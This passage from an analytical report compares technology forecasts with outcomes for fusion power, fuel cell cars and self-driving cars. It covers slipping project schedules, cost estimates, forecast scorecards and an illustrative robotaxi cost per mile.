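Neither slope differs significantly from zero. The fit statistics in the table imply a 95% range of about −0.66 to 0.15 for first power, which rules out −1, the slope for a fixed date. For commercial plants the range is about −1.05 to 0.19, so the data can barely distinguish a fixed date from one that recedes as fast as time passes.

The data are also less reliable than the decimals make them look. Takeda and colleagues treated any number in a publication as its authors' view, even when the authors were repeating the joke that fusion is always decades away. At least 11 of the 26 entries for commercial plants are versions of "always 30 years away" or "always 50 years away", and one of these comes from a book that mentions the phrase to dispel it. The number in the joke fell from 50 in the 2000s to 40 around 2015 and 30 by 2018, which accounts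 for part of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion.

The list has only one statement about first power from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was "10 or 20 years away". The figure of 19.3 years for 1992 depends almost entirely on that remark. Takeda and colleagues also count Dean's history as a 2005 forecast of a demonstration plant in 2025, but Dean was reporting the 1990 panel's target, which the government had abandoned by 2005.

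Takeda, who is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, repeated the 17.8-year figure in Gizmodo. Turchi (2022), a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, gives a less encouraging account in *Fusion power's future*, recalling that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. That would be a slope of +1, with the expected wait growing by a year each year, though it is a recollection and not a count of forecasts. The review suggests that until about 2012 the expected date of first power receded roughly as fast as time passed, or faster. The date has been steadier since then, but whether it is more accurate will not be clear until around 2040.

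### How four projects have slipped

The schedules of individual machines are easier to score, because each has a named builder and a fairly definite milestone.

| Project and milestone | Earlier date | Latest date or result |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, first operation | 2016 (set in 2006), 2025 (set in 2016) | 2034 (set in 2024) |
| ITER, deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 (set in 2016) | 2039 (set in 2024) |
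| NIF, ignition | About 2010 (as of 2004) | December 2022 |
| SPARC, first operation | 2025 (set by 2021) | 2027 (as of February 2026) |
| Helion's Polaris, net electricity | 2024 (set in 2021) | Not shown; company has changed the goal |
| Helion's Orion, 50 megawatts | 2029 (set in 2023) | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

ITER is a research machine and will not generate electricity. Its planned first operation was ten years away in 2006, nine in 2016 and ten in 2024. The last delay is less bad than it looks, because the managers decided to start with a more complete machine, and the date for using deuterium-tritium fuel moved back only four years between 2016 and 2024. The 2024 schedule has held so far, with about eight years to go. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth of the tokamak's nine sections was installed almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs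 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed in late November and that the other two are due by mid-2027.

NIF is the only one of the four projects that has passed its milestone. In 2004 Dean wrote that it aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. Ignition came in 2022, about 12 years late, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the delay that NIF would never succeed. But NIF's path to a power plant has slipped further. In 1998 the leaders of laser fusion research proposed to decide on a demonstration plant around 2023, but by then NIF had only just got net energy from a pellet. They never received the money for that timetable either.

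Lack of money is a weaker excuse for the leading private companies. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital in the fusion industry (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). It is building a tokamak called SPARC, whose unusually strong magnets let the company aim for a Q above 10 with a fairly small machine. In 2021 CFS planned to run SPARC in 2025, but by February 2026 the date had moved to 2027 (Blum, *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, 2026). A two-year slip on a four-year forecast would fail the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, but it is small by fusion's standards.

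In August 2026 the chief executive of CFS said that SPARC was "about 80% complete", as Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. Shankland wrote that month that it would start "in coming months". The machine will begin with low-power plasmas and work up to net energy. CFS's planned power plant, ARC, is still due in the early 2030s. That date has hardly moved since the company's launch in 2018, when it talked of fusion power on the grid within 15 years, but the delay to SPARC leaves less time to learn from it before building ARC. SPARC should soon test whether a well-funded tokamak can reach net energy close to the date its builders chose, which the 1976 plan never got the chance to do.

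Helion Energy, whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, has made the boldest promises. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils. Helion says more than 85% of the plasma's energy becomes useful electricity in its models, so the machine could in principle make net electricity at a very low Q.

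Helion said in 2021 that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. No published results had confirmed net power by June 2026, according to Scientific American. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has since changed its stated goal for Polaris to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Helion explained that the industry had no good definition of net electricity, but the usual meaning, more electricity than the machine consumes, is clear enough. A machine could meet the new goal while using far more electricity than it makes.

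Outside physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. John Slough, a co-founder who has split with the company, argues that violent collisions make this kind of plasma unstable. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics disputes Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies to both that its pulses are over before these effects become serious. Outsiders can't check this claim because the company publishes very little data on its plasma's performance.

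In 2023 Helion agreed to open a plant called Orion by 2028 and to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2029, with penalties if it failed. In February 2026 its chief executive still expected to send the first electricity to the grid in 2028. During 2026, however, Helion removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and a company official has ruled out full power in 2028. The same official said that the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying any electricity, so Helion may be able to meet the deadline without delivering power.

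## What became of the forecasts for fuel cell cars?

In the late 1990s, several carmakers expected to make fuel cells cheap and durable enough for cars by 2004. NASA had used fuel cells in spacecraft since the 1960s, so the carmakers, unlike fusion researchers, weren't waiting for a scientific result.

### What has to become cheap

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air to produce electricity and water. *Toward a Sustainable Energy Future* (Stroh, 2003) describes the process. Hydrogen enters on one side, where a catalyst, usually platinum, splits it into ions and electrons. The ions cross a barrier called the electrolyte, while the electrons go around it through an external circuit, where they can drive a motor. On the other side, the ions and electrons combine with oxygen to form water. One cell produces only about two-thirds of a volt, so a car needs a stack of hundreds.

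A cheap stack would not be enough for parity with a gasoline car, because the stack is only part of the cost. *Investment in the infrastructure for hydrogen passenger cars* (Bento 2015) put the cost of a high-pressure tank at $15 to $19 per kilowatt-hour of hydrogen stored, even with mass production, when the US goal for 2015 was $2. A tank holding five kilograms would therefore cost roughly $2,500 to $3,200, compared with $330 at the goal. Hydrogen would cost $7.70 to $12.90 a kilogram at the first stations, against a goal of $2 to $3. A station cost about $1 million in Europe and $5 million to $6 million in Japan. One estimate for a European network came to €60 billion for 16 million cars, or €3,750 per car.

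### The promises and the sales

Los Alamos National Laboratory began developing fuel cells for road vehicles in 1977, with a grant of $25,000. By 1980 its researchers had a fuel cell golf cart and a design for a passenger car. Bruce Lin, who blogs about catalytic engineering, later collected predictions of when fuel cell cars would reach volume production. The earliest, from 1980, gave the year as 1990, according to Green Car Reports.

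Carmakers' forecasts became much more specific in the late 1990s. Ford and Daimler-Benz set a goal of more than 100,000 cars a year by 2004, and by 2001 GM, Toyota and Honda had also announced hydrogen cars for about 2004. The Ford and Daimler-Benz goal looks less reckless given how fast costs had been falling. A fuel cell powertrain would have cost $3 million to produce in about 1988, but by about 1998 it cost about $30,000, compared with $3,000 for an ordinary engine and transmission (WardsAuto's *Fuel Cells*). If costs had kept falling at that rate, 37% a year, the remaining tenfold gap would have closed around 2003.

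They then postponed the launch, blaming technical problems, high costs and the lack of filling stations. In September 2009 a group of carmakers that included Daimler, GM and Toyota told governments and energy companies that they planned to sell fuel cell cars by 2015, which was six years away, as the launch had been in 1998. Hyundai met that target with a car in 2013, and Toyota did so with the Mirai in December 2014. But Ford and Nissan never followed, and Daimler canceled its fuel cell program for passenger cars in April 2020, according to The Drive's *Why We Still Can’t Deliver on the Promise of Hydrogen Cars* (2020).

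Forecasts of volume were much less accurate than the second round of launch dates. Assembly Magazine reported one that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan made in about 2009. Japan's government published its targets in 2016 (*Japan eyes 40,000 fuel cell cars, 160 hydrogen stations by 2020*, The Japan Times, 2016).

| Forecast or target | Result |
|---|---|
| Prediction of 1980: volume production by 1990 | No |
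| Ford and Daimler-Benz, about 1998: over 100,000 cars a year by 2004 | Launch postponed |
| Frost & Sullivan, about 2009: 120,000 on the road by 2015 | About 4,000 worldwide around 2017 |
| Toyota, 2015: over 30,000 sales a year "around or after 2020" | 1,168 in 2025 |
| Japan, 2016: 40,000 vehicles by 2020 and 200,000 by 2025 | Missed both |
| California: 100 stations by 2020 | 40 in April 2020, 37 in December 2026 |

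Toyota (2015) gave its forecast no end date by writing "or after". But worldwide sales by all makers peaked at 20,704 in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Hydrogen Vehicle Sales Decline for Second Consecutive Year* (2025). Japan was even further from its 2025 target. Even the whole world can't have bought more than about 175,000 vehicles by the end of 2025, since there were only about 4,000 around 2017 and no year since then has exceeded the 2022 peak. Japan still has until 2030 to reach its target of 800,000, but Japanese buyers bought only 430 in 2025 (Argus' *China, S Korea drove rebound in 2025 H2 vehicle sales* (2026)).

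Some skeptics also gave dates that were too early. Ferdinand Piëch, then head of Volkswagen, doubted that fleets would appear by 2003 and suggested 2011 for sales or leases in significant numbers (SAE's *Hydrogen fuel cells* (2020)). Peter Lehman, who ran a fleet of fuel cell golf carts in California, told WardsAuto that mass production would not make economic sense until 2020 or 2025. He was right that it would not happen sooner, but it still has not happened. Joseph Romm, a critic of hydrogen, did best because he did not predict when the cars would succeed. In 2007 he bet $1,000 that fuel cell vehicles would not reach 1% of new US sales in any year through 2015, and won.

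South Korea is the main exception to the decline. Hyundai has sold 50,262 fuel cell vehicles there (Linders's *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea* (2026)). Worldwide, Hyundai sold 6,861 in 2025, 79% more than the year before, while Toyota's sales fell by 39% (SNE Research's *Global FCEV Market Grows 24.4% YoY in 2025* (2026)). World sales recovered to 16,011 that year, partly because Chinese buyers of commercial vehicles wanted to buy before a tax change.

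*Toyota Mirai нового модельного года* (Сечнев, 2026) reports that Toyota sold 212 Mirais in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, 35% more than a year earlier, but that the number of public hydrogen stations had roughly halved. The 37 left on the mainland are all in California, the only state where Toyota still sells the car. Some owners have sued Toyota over the poor fueling network. The 2027 model costs at least $53,170, including a $15,000 fuel card. *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?* (Heptinstall, 2026) reports that Toyota is keeping the car in production partly to collect data for commercial vehicles.

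### A low cost at an imaginary volume

Few of these forecasts gave a date for cost parity. The closest were the US Department of Energy's (DOE) targets for the cost of a fuel cell system, which is the stack plus its pumps, compressor and other equipment. DOE's goal for 2015 had been $30 per kilowatt, according to Bento. This later became $40 by 2020, with an undated "ultimate" target of $30. DOE's *Fuel Cell Technologies Office FY 2015 Budget* treats less than $40 as competitive for cars.

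To track progress, DOE paid a contractor to estimate costs each year. The contractor took the best components demonstrated in laboratories, designed a system around them, and calculated what each manufacturing step would cost at different production rates. *Fuel Cell System Cost* (Wilson, Kleen and Papageorgopoulos, 2017) reports one round of results. *Early Market Transportation Fuel Cell Cost* (Padgett and Kleen, 2020) gives cost estimates for a car that people could buy, the 2017 Mirai.

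| | Systems made per year | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2020 | 500,000 | $40 |
| Laboratory technology, 2017 estimate | 500,000 | $45 |
| Laboratory technology, 2017 estimate | 10,000 | $79 |
| Laboratory technology, 2017 estimate | 1,000 | $179 |
| Toyota Mirai, 2020 estimate | 3,000, close to actual output | $165 |

By the $45 figure, fuel cells had almost reached parity by 2017. But at $165 per kilowatt, the Mirai's 96-kilowatt system cost nearly $16,000 to make, excluding the motor, the battery and any profit. At $30 per kilowatt it would cost about $2,900, close to the 1998 price of an ordinary engine and transmission. The $165 is an engineering estimate rather than Toyota's own figure, but it is for a real car at a realistic production volume.

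Most of the gap between $45 and $165 per kilowatt comes from production volume, and the rest comes from durability and the age of the design. Toyota had to offer an eight-year warranty with the materials available when production began, so it used titanium plates instead of steel and nearly three times as much platinum-group metal per square centimeter as the laboratory design. These choices added $45 to $50 per kilowatt. The laboratory estimates were based on performance when the system was new and did not fully account for wear.

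The US Department of Energy (DOE) stated its assumptions, and Wilson and colleagues gave the cost at 1,000 systems a year in the same document as the headline figure. They also expected costs to miss the targets, projecting $43 for 2020 and $36 for 2025 at the highest volume. But DOE publicity announced that the program had "Reduced high volume automotive fuel cell costs by 50% since 2007". The 50% was the fall in a calculated cost, from $106 to $53, for factories that nobody had built. In a later estimate for trucks, DOE cautioned readers to understand its assumptions before comparing the estimate with systems now in production (US Department of Energy's *Heavy Duty Fuel Cell System Cost*).

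The assumption of 500,000 systems a year matters less than it seems. In the 2017 estimates, cost falls from $179 at 1,000 systems a year to $64 at 20,000 and $45 at 500,000, so Toyota's planned 30,000 a year would have achieved most of the saving. Toyota was building a new stack factory for that volume and called manufacturing at scale "critical to achieving lower system costs" (Toyota, 2018), but it had made only about 3,000 cars the year before.

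Toyota needed to sell far more fuel cell cars to make them much cheaper, but it could not sell far more at the existing price. Bento estimated that fuel cells might achieve a learning rate of 20%, like solar panels, and noted that the rate for wind turbines had been only about 10%. For the cost of fuel cells to fall from $165 to $30, cumulative production would have to grow 200-fold at the higher rate and more than 70,000-fold at the lower one. Bento's 20% estimate came from projected costs, so it did not show that costs would fall that quickly as real sales grew.

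Filling stations created a second circular problem, because drivers want stations before they buy a car and fuel companies want cars on the road before they build stations. In 2016 Japan had about 80 stations, some not yet open, and 400 fuel cell vehicles, or five vehicles per station. Its plan for 2020 implied 250 per station. A sparse network is also easily disrupted. In 2019 an explosion at a hydrogen plant in Santa Clara, California, cut off supplies to nine of the area's eleven stations, and Toyota refunded several months of lease payments to Mirai drivers across the state.

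### Meanwhile, batteries got cheaper

DOE compared the fuel cell with the gasoline engine, but fuel cell cars also had to compete with battery cars. Carmakers were interested in fuel cells largely because governments wanted cars with no exhaust emissions, and battery cars could meet the same rules. In the early 2010s it was reasonable to expect batteries to lose. Battery cars were selling slowly, and in a 2014 KPMG survey of the car industry, fuel cell cars scored 69% for importance to the industry's future and battery cars 59%. Bento warned that year that a long delay could spoil the market for fuel cells if competing technologies improved.

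The rivals did improve. The Drive reports that the price-performance of small lithium-ion cells had been improving by about 7% a year on average, and car batteries got cheaper faster than most people had forecast. DOE's estimate of fuel cell costs fell at a similar rate, about 8% a year between 2007 and 2017, but it assumed high-volume production. Battery makers already had customers, who had been buying lithium-ion cells in video cameras and other electronics since the early 1990s, so the industry could build up volume long before its cells went into cars.

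By spring 2020 Americans had bought 1.3 million plug-in cars and about 8,000 hydrogen cars. Fuel cells had also lost much of their technical advantage. The Mirai was the first zero-emission car with a range above 300 miles, but by 2016 the Tesla Model S could go farther. Filling a tank with hydrogen takes about five minutes, but by 2020 a Porsche Taycan could charge to 80% in 20 minutes, and most drivers of battery cars charge at home. If the hydrogen is made from electricity, a fuel cell car also uses more electricity per mile than a battery car, because making the hydrogen, compressing it and turning it back into electricity all waste energy, and a cheaper fuel cell stack would not reduce that loss.

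Supporters of hydrogen now put more hope in trucks, which need long range and quick refueling. Toyota has agreed to take a one-third stake in Cellcentric, a fuel cell company that Daimler Truck and Volvo own (Vimal (2026), in *Toyota takes one-third stake in fuel cell JV Cellcentric*). But worldwide sales in the first half of 2026 were about 530 fuel cell trucks and 158,000 battery trucks (Bergenson (2026), in *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge*). In a German survey of fleet operators, the share who expected hydrogen trucks to be in at least partial use by 2030 fell from 80% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Toyota also plans a fuel cell version of its Hilux pickup for 2028, although the refueling network it would use has gained one station in three years (Popa (2026), in *Toyota's hydrogen pickup beats its electric one on every number*).

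### Forklifts and home heating

Fuel cells have found buyers where the competition is weaker. By May 2013 more than 40,000 Japanese homes had a subsidized "Ene-Farm" unit for electricity and heat. The units make their hydrogen from piped gas, so the owner needs no filling station. DOE considered stationary fuel cells competitive below $1,500 per kilowatt, nearly forty times its threshold for cars. A home unit can run for much of the day, while a car engine is idle most of the time, so the home unit's cost can be spread over many more hours. The DOE figure is a target and does not show that the Japanese units had reached parity.

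Warehouses buy fuel cell forklifts because they are quiet, emit no fumes, can work almost continuously, and need less equipment and floor space than battery forklifts. One filling point can serve a whole fleet. US stimulus money after 2009 helped start this market, and by 2013 some companies were buying the forklifts without a subsidy. These companies were paying for convenience, so their purchases don't show that fuel cells had reached cost parity.

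Neither market has helped fuel cells as much as consumer electronics helped batteries. Manufacturers shipped about 66,000 fuel cells of all kinds in 2013, mostly for stationary use, and a home unit is far less powerful than a car's stack. ClearEdge Power closed abruptly in 2014 even though it was one of the three leading makers of larger stationary systems.

### Successive waves of enthusiasm

Hydrogen was one of several fuels that were supposed to replace gasoline. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016) traced American attention to these fuels from 1980 to 2013 in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*. They selected 963 New York Times articles, and five coders marked each positive or negative statement about a technology. They counted a period as hype if both the number of articles and the share of positive statements were rising. This definition does not require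 the expectations to have been unrealistic.

Attention moved from methanol and natural gas around 1990 to battery cars in the mid-1990s, then to hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels in the 2000s, and back to plug-in cars from about 2008. Melton and colleagues date the hydrogen wave to 1999–2008. Carmakers presented an average of 15 hydrogen prototypes a year between 1999 and 2003, before press coverage became most favorable. DOE's yearly funding for hydrogen and fuel cells rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, then fell by more than two-thirds by 2013. Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress in 2009 that mass deployment of hydrogen cars was unlikely within 20 years.

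The carmakers may have chosen their timing partly for tactical reasons. California had required them to sell zero-emission cars, and they turned to hydrogen when batteries looked inadequate. Bento cites a suggestion that they promised fuel cell cars and then sounded more modest, which discouraged regulators from assuming the technology was ready and tightening the rules. Melton and colleagues partly blame governments, which announced sales goals without plans for reaching them and shifted their support from one fuel to the next.

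The study is limited as evidence about forecasts because it measures enthusiasm rather than accuracy. It relies on one newspaper, which printed only 11 articles on hydrogen cars in the peak year of 2003, and its coders agreed only fairly to moderately well after allowing for chance. Melton and colleagues also could not tell whether hype had helped or harmed the technologies. In their data, plug-in cars looked much like the earlier technologies that had disappointed. President Obama had wanted a million plug-in cars on American roads by 2015, but they made up only 0.7% of new sales in 2014 and the country missed the goal. Sales passed a million within about five years of the deadline.

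## How wrong were the forecasts for self-driving cars?

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, so self-driving cars have got further than fusion power or cultured meat. But they arrived years later than most carmakers had forecast, and no one can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

### What "self-driving" meant

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow highway traffic, but a person has to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within a set area and set conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Today's robotaxis are Level 4.

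Many forecasters did not say which level of automation they meant. The everyday meaning of "self-driving" has also loosened, according to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT who has scored his own predictions every January since 2018. When he began, the term meant that a car needed no human input once it had a destination. Now it means that no one sits in the driver's seat, though someone may monitor the car remotely and occasionally send it instructions (Wladawsky-Berger 2025, summarizing Brooks's 2025 scorecard).

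Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on how the question is worded. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* describes a forecasting tournament that asked in November 2017 whether Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. The crowd's estimate fell from about 75% to 15%. In March 2018 the organizers ruled that the answer was yes, because the question counted rides for members of a test program, even with an employee in the car, as long as the employee was not in the driver's seat. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, so by the ordinary meaning of the question, the crowd was right to be doubtful.

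### Dated forecasts and what happened

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues collected 36 dated industry forecasts in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. Gizmodo and Rinehart (2024) list others in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*. The table gives a selection from all three.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, early 2000s | A third of ground forces autonomous by 2015 (a target) | Missed |
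| Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars commercially available before 2017 | Missed; public driverless taxis from 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2014 | Self-driving cars ubiquitous by 2019 | Missed |
| Ford, 2015 | Self-driving cars in predefined areas by 2020, not necessarily Ford's | Arguably right |
| Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
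| Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, not all fully autonomous | Missed |
| BMW, 2016 | Cars of Levels 3 to 5 in production by 2021 | Missed |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car by 2020 | March 2021, in Japan |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Level 4 vehicles in limited areas, probably within five years | Right |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla owners' cars working as driverless taxis by 2020 | Missed |
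| Elon Musk, 2019 | A Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals in about two years | About five years late |
| Aurora, 2019 | Self-driving taxis on the road by 2024 | Right, though not Aurora's |

Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of their 36 industry forecasts as missed by September 2022, and none as met. Their search was not exhaustive. Most of the other 13 forecasts had not come due, so those scored first were the ones with the most optimistic dates. Agrawal and colleagues also scored a little harshly. Ford's 2015 forecast described something close to the service that Waymo opened in Phoenix five years later. Honda's Level 3 car came about three months late, which Gizmodo counts as a success and Agrawal and colleagues count as a miss. Both verdicts are defensible, because Honda had spoken of mass production and then built only 100 of the cars, for lease. Counting both forecasts as correct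 would still leave 21 misses out of 23.

Companies were slightly more optimistic than outsiders. The median industry forecast was for four years ahead, compared with six years in published studies, which came mostly from research organizations and government agencies.

Musk predicted shorter and shorter waits for self-driving cars, but his forecasts did not come true. In 2013 he expected Tesla to be making self-driving cars in three years. In 2016 he predicted driverless cars in two years, in 2019 he predicted a driverless taxi service in one year, and in 2021 he said the technology would be ready by the end of that year. Although these were different products, the shrinking wait made the technology look nearly finished. Tesla did not carry passengers without an employee in the car until 2026.

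Specialists' forecasts slipped as well. In 2021 and again in 2023, the consultancy McKinsey asked people in the industry to forecast dates for self-driving cars. The dates they gave in 2023 were on average two to three years later, with large-scale robotaxi services expected around 2030. The expected wait had therefore not shortened in the two years between the surveys.

### Those who expected a delay

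Some people inside the industry were cautious from the start. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said no company was close to Level 5, as Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* reports. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any condition without human help would never exist.

McKinsey's 2017 forecast succeeded because it distinguished building a self-driving car from proving it safe. McKinsey warned that validation might take years, since the cars had to encounter many uncommon situations. A rough calculation shows why. About 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023, or one for every 80 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers, a company would need about three times that distance, 240 million miles, without a single death. Waymo passed 300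 million autonomous miles only in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Injuries are much more common, so companies can gather evidence on them sooner. A study by Waymo and insurance researchers found that its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

Brooks's record is good but not perfect. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and restricted hours would reach a major US city no earlier than 2022, and ten of them no earlier than 2025. Both forecasts were right, unless the Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo had a service in 2020, count as a major city. But he also expected no service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032, and Waymo offered something very close to that in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks could reply that cars with remote helpers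 are not driverless, but this forecast was probably too pessimistic, which is the only way a "no earlier than" forecast can be wrong.

### A lost bet at 60%

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet in early 2016 that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He offered even odds, and in April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. About a dozen people took the bet, and he lost to all of them.

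Losing does not prove that Christiano's 60% was wrong, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. GM's statement that it expected to be ready in 2019 gave no probability, so anyone planning around it could only treat it as a promise, which GM broke. A probability has to be scored differently, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Christiano's 60% scored 0.36, while a skeptic who had said 10% would have scored 0.01.

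The skeptic's advantage may have been mostly luck. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p will on average score

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Christiano later decided that 30–40% would have been a reasonable estimate in 2016. If the true probability, q, was 35%, then forecasts of 60% and 10% were equally far off, and both would score 0.29 on average. Christiano likewise says that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. But nobody can observe q. A dozen bets on one event are also only one test, so they provide little evidence about whether Christiano was generally overconfident.

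When Christiano settled the bets in 2023, he gave a new median of about two and a half years, or early 2026, for service in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo was operating in six metropolitan areas in February 2026. By September it had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The second forecast was therefore too early by several months at most, whereas the event in the original bet came about three years late.

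Christiano also disputes that experts were wildly optimistic. Most people he consulted thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought that figure was crazy. He attributes the impression of general optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. The six-year median in the published studies suggests that optimism was more widespread than that. But researchers who doubted self-driving cars altogether may never have published a date, which would make the field look more optimistic than it was in both the studies and the headlines.

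### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of this year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. That month, it planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). But by the end of October it had added about nine, all in the United States.

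Tesla is well behind Waymo. It offers rides with no employee on board in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Musk declared victory over Waymo in October after Tesla's cars covered more miles in Austin for one week, but Waymo was driving seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla now claims 10 million autonomous miles, though that total may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Musk had expected the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, by about 2021. It now carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. Tesla says it may also deliver the first ones to private buyers by the end of 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

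In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, roughly the same scale as Waymo at the time. Its rival Pony.ai said in November that its newest cars in Guangzhou were covering their operating costs.

Many other companies gave up. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber disposed of its self-driving unit in 2020. Lyft did the same in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen pulled out of their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and GM stopped funding Cruise in 2024. By late 2022 the industry had spent at least $160 billion, according to one estimate that Rinehart cites.

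### What a driverless mile costs

GM's forecast of less than $1 a mile by 2025 was cautious for its time. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX expected driverless electric taxis to cost about 16 cents a mile in 2021 and 10 cents by 2030. The investment firm ARK Invest expected 35 cents by about 2020. RethinkX assumed that regulators would approve the cars by about 2021 and that each car would drive ten times as many miles a year as a private car and last 500,000 miles. ARK also assumed that each car would be used very heavily, which spread its cost over more miles.

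Waymo does not publish its costs, but data from California's regulator allow a partial check on these assumptions. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). The average car therefore drove roughly 170 miles a day, or 62,000 a year. That is about five times the mileage of a typical private car and half of what RethinkX assumed.

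No passenger was on board for 47.9% of those miles, because the cars were driving to pickups, waiting for work or moving between areas. Waymo had to drive 1.9 miles for every paid mile, so a fare of $1 a mile would cover costs only if each mile driven cost less than 52 cents. Uber's drivers also drive without passengers between customers, but they pay for those miles themselves.

The next table combines the Californian mileage, empty share and number of remote interventions with round prices. The prices are illustrative assumptions, not figures from Waymo.

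| Item | Assumption | Cents per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $100,000, replaced after five years | 62 |
| Electricity, repairs and tires | 15 cents per mile driven | 29 |
| Insurance and claims | $8,000 a year | 25 |
| Cleaning, charging staff and parking | $20 a day | 23 |
| Remote assistance | Five minutes per intervention at $40 an hour | 3 |

The total in this example is about $1.40. Reducing empty driving to 20% of miles would lower it to about 92 cents, while halving the price of the car to $50,000 would lower it to about $1.10. Neither change would bring the cost close to RethinkX's 16 cents.

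Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. At a few minutes each, these interventions cost surprisingly little, although Brooks argues that remote staff reduce the savings from removing the driver. The full cost of support must be higher, because staff also have to be on duty when no car needs them, and some problems require a crew on the spot. Insurance is the cost most likely to fall, if Waymo's low rate of injury crashes persists.

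Robotaxi fares are weak evidence of what a ride costs to provide. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found in spring 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. By the end of that year, Waymo's premium over Uber had shrunk from 31% to about 13%. Waymo may be able to charge more because passengers prefer to ride without a driver, or because it has too few cars to meet demand. A company can also charge less than its costs to win customers. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, it charged a flat $4.20 while paying an employee to sit in every car.

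On the average Californian trip of 4.25 miles, a $20 fare comes to about $4.70 a mile, far above the $1.40 in the example. If the example's assumptions are even roughly right, Waymo's fares in San Francisco more than cover the direct cost of running a car. That cost excludes Waymo's spending on engineers, mapping, depots and new cities. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, but those figures also cover other businesses, so they can't be used to calculate Waymo's cost per ride.

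### Wrong about the destination or only the date?

Forecasts of taxis that drive themselves around part of a city were wrong mainly about the date. Google's 2012 forecast was at least three years too early. GM's plan for large-scale service in 2019 was six or seven years too early, and another company ended up providing the service. Concluding around 2022 that the technology would never work would have been a worse mistake.

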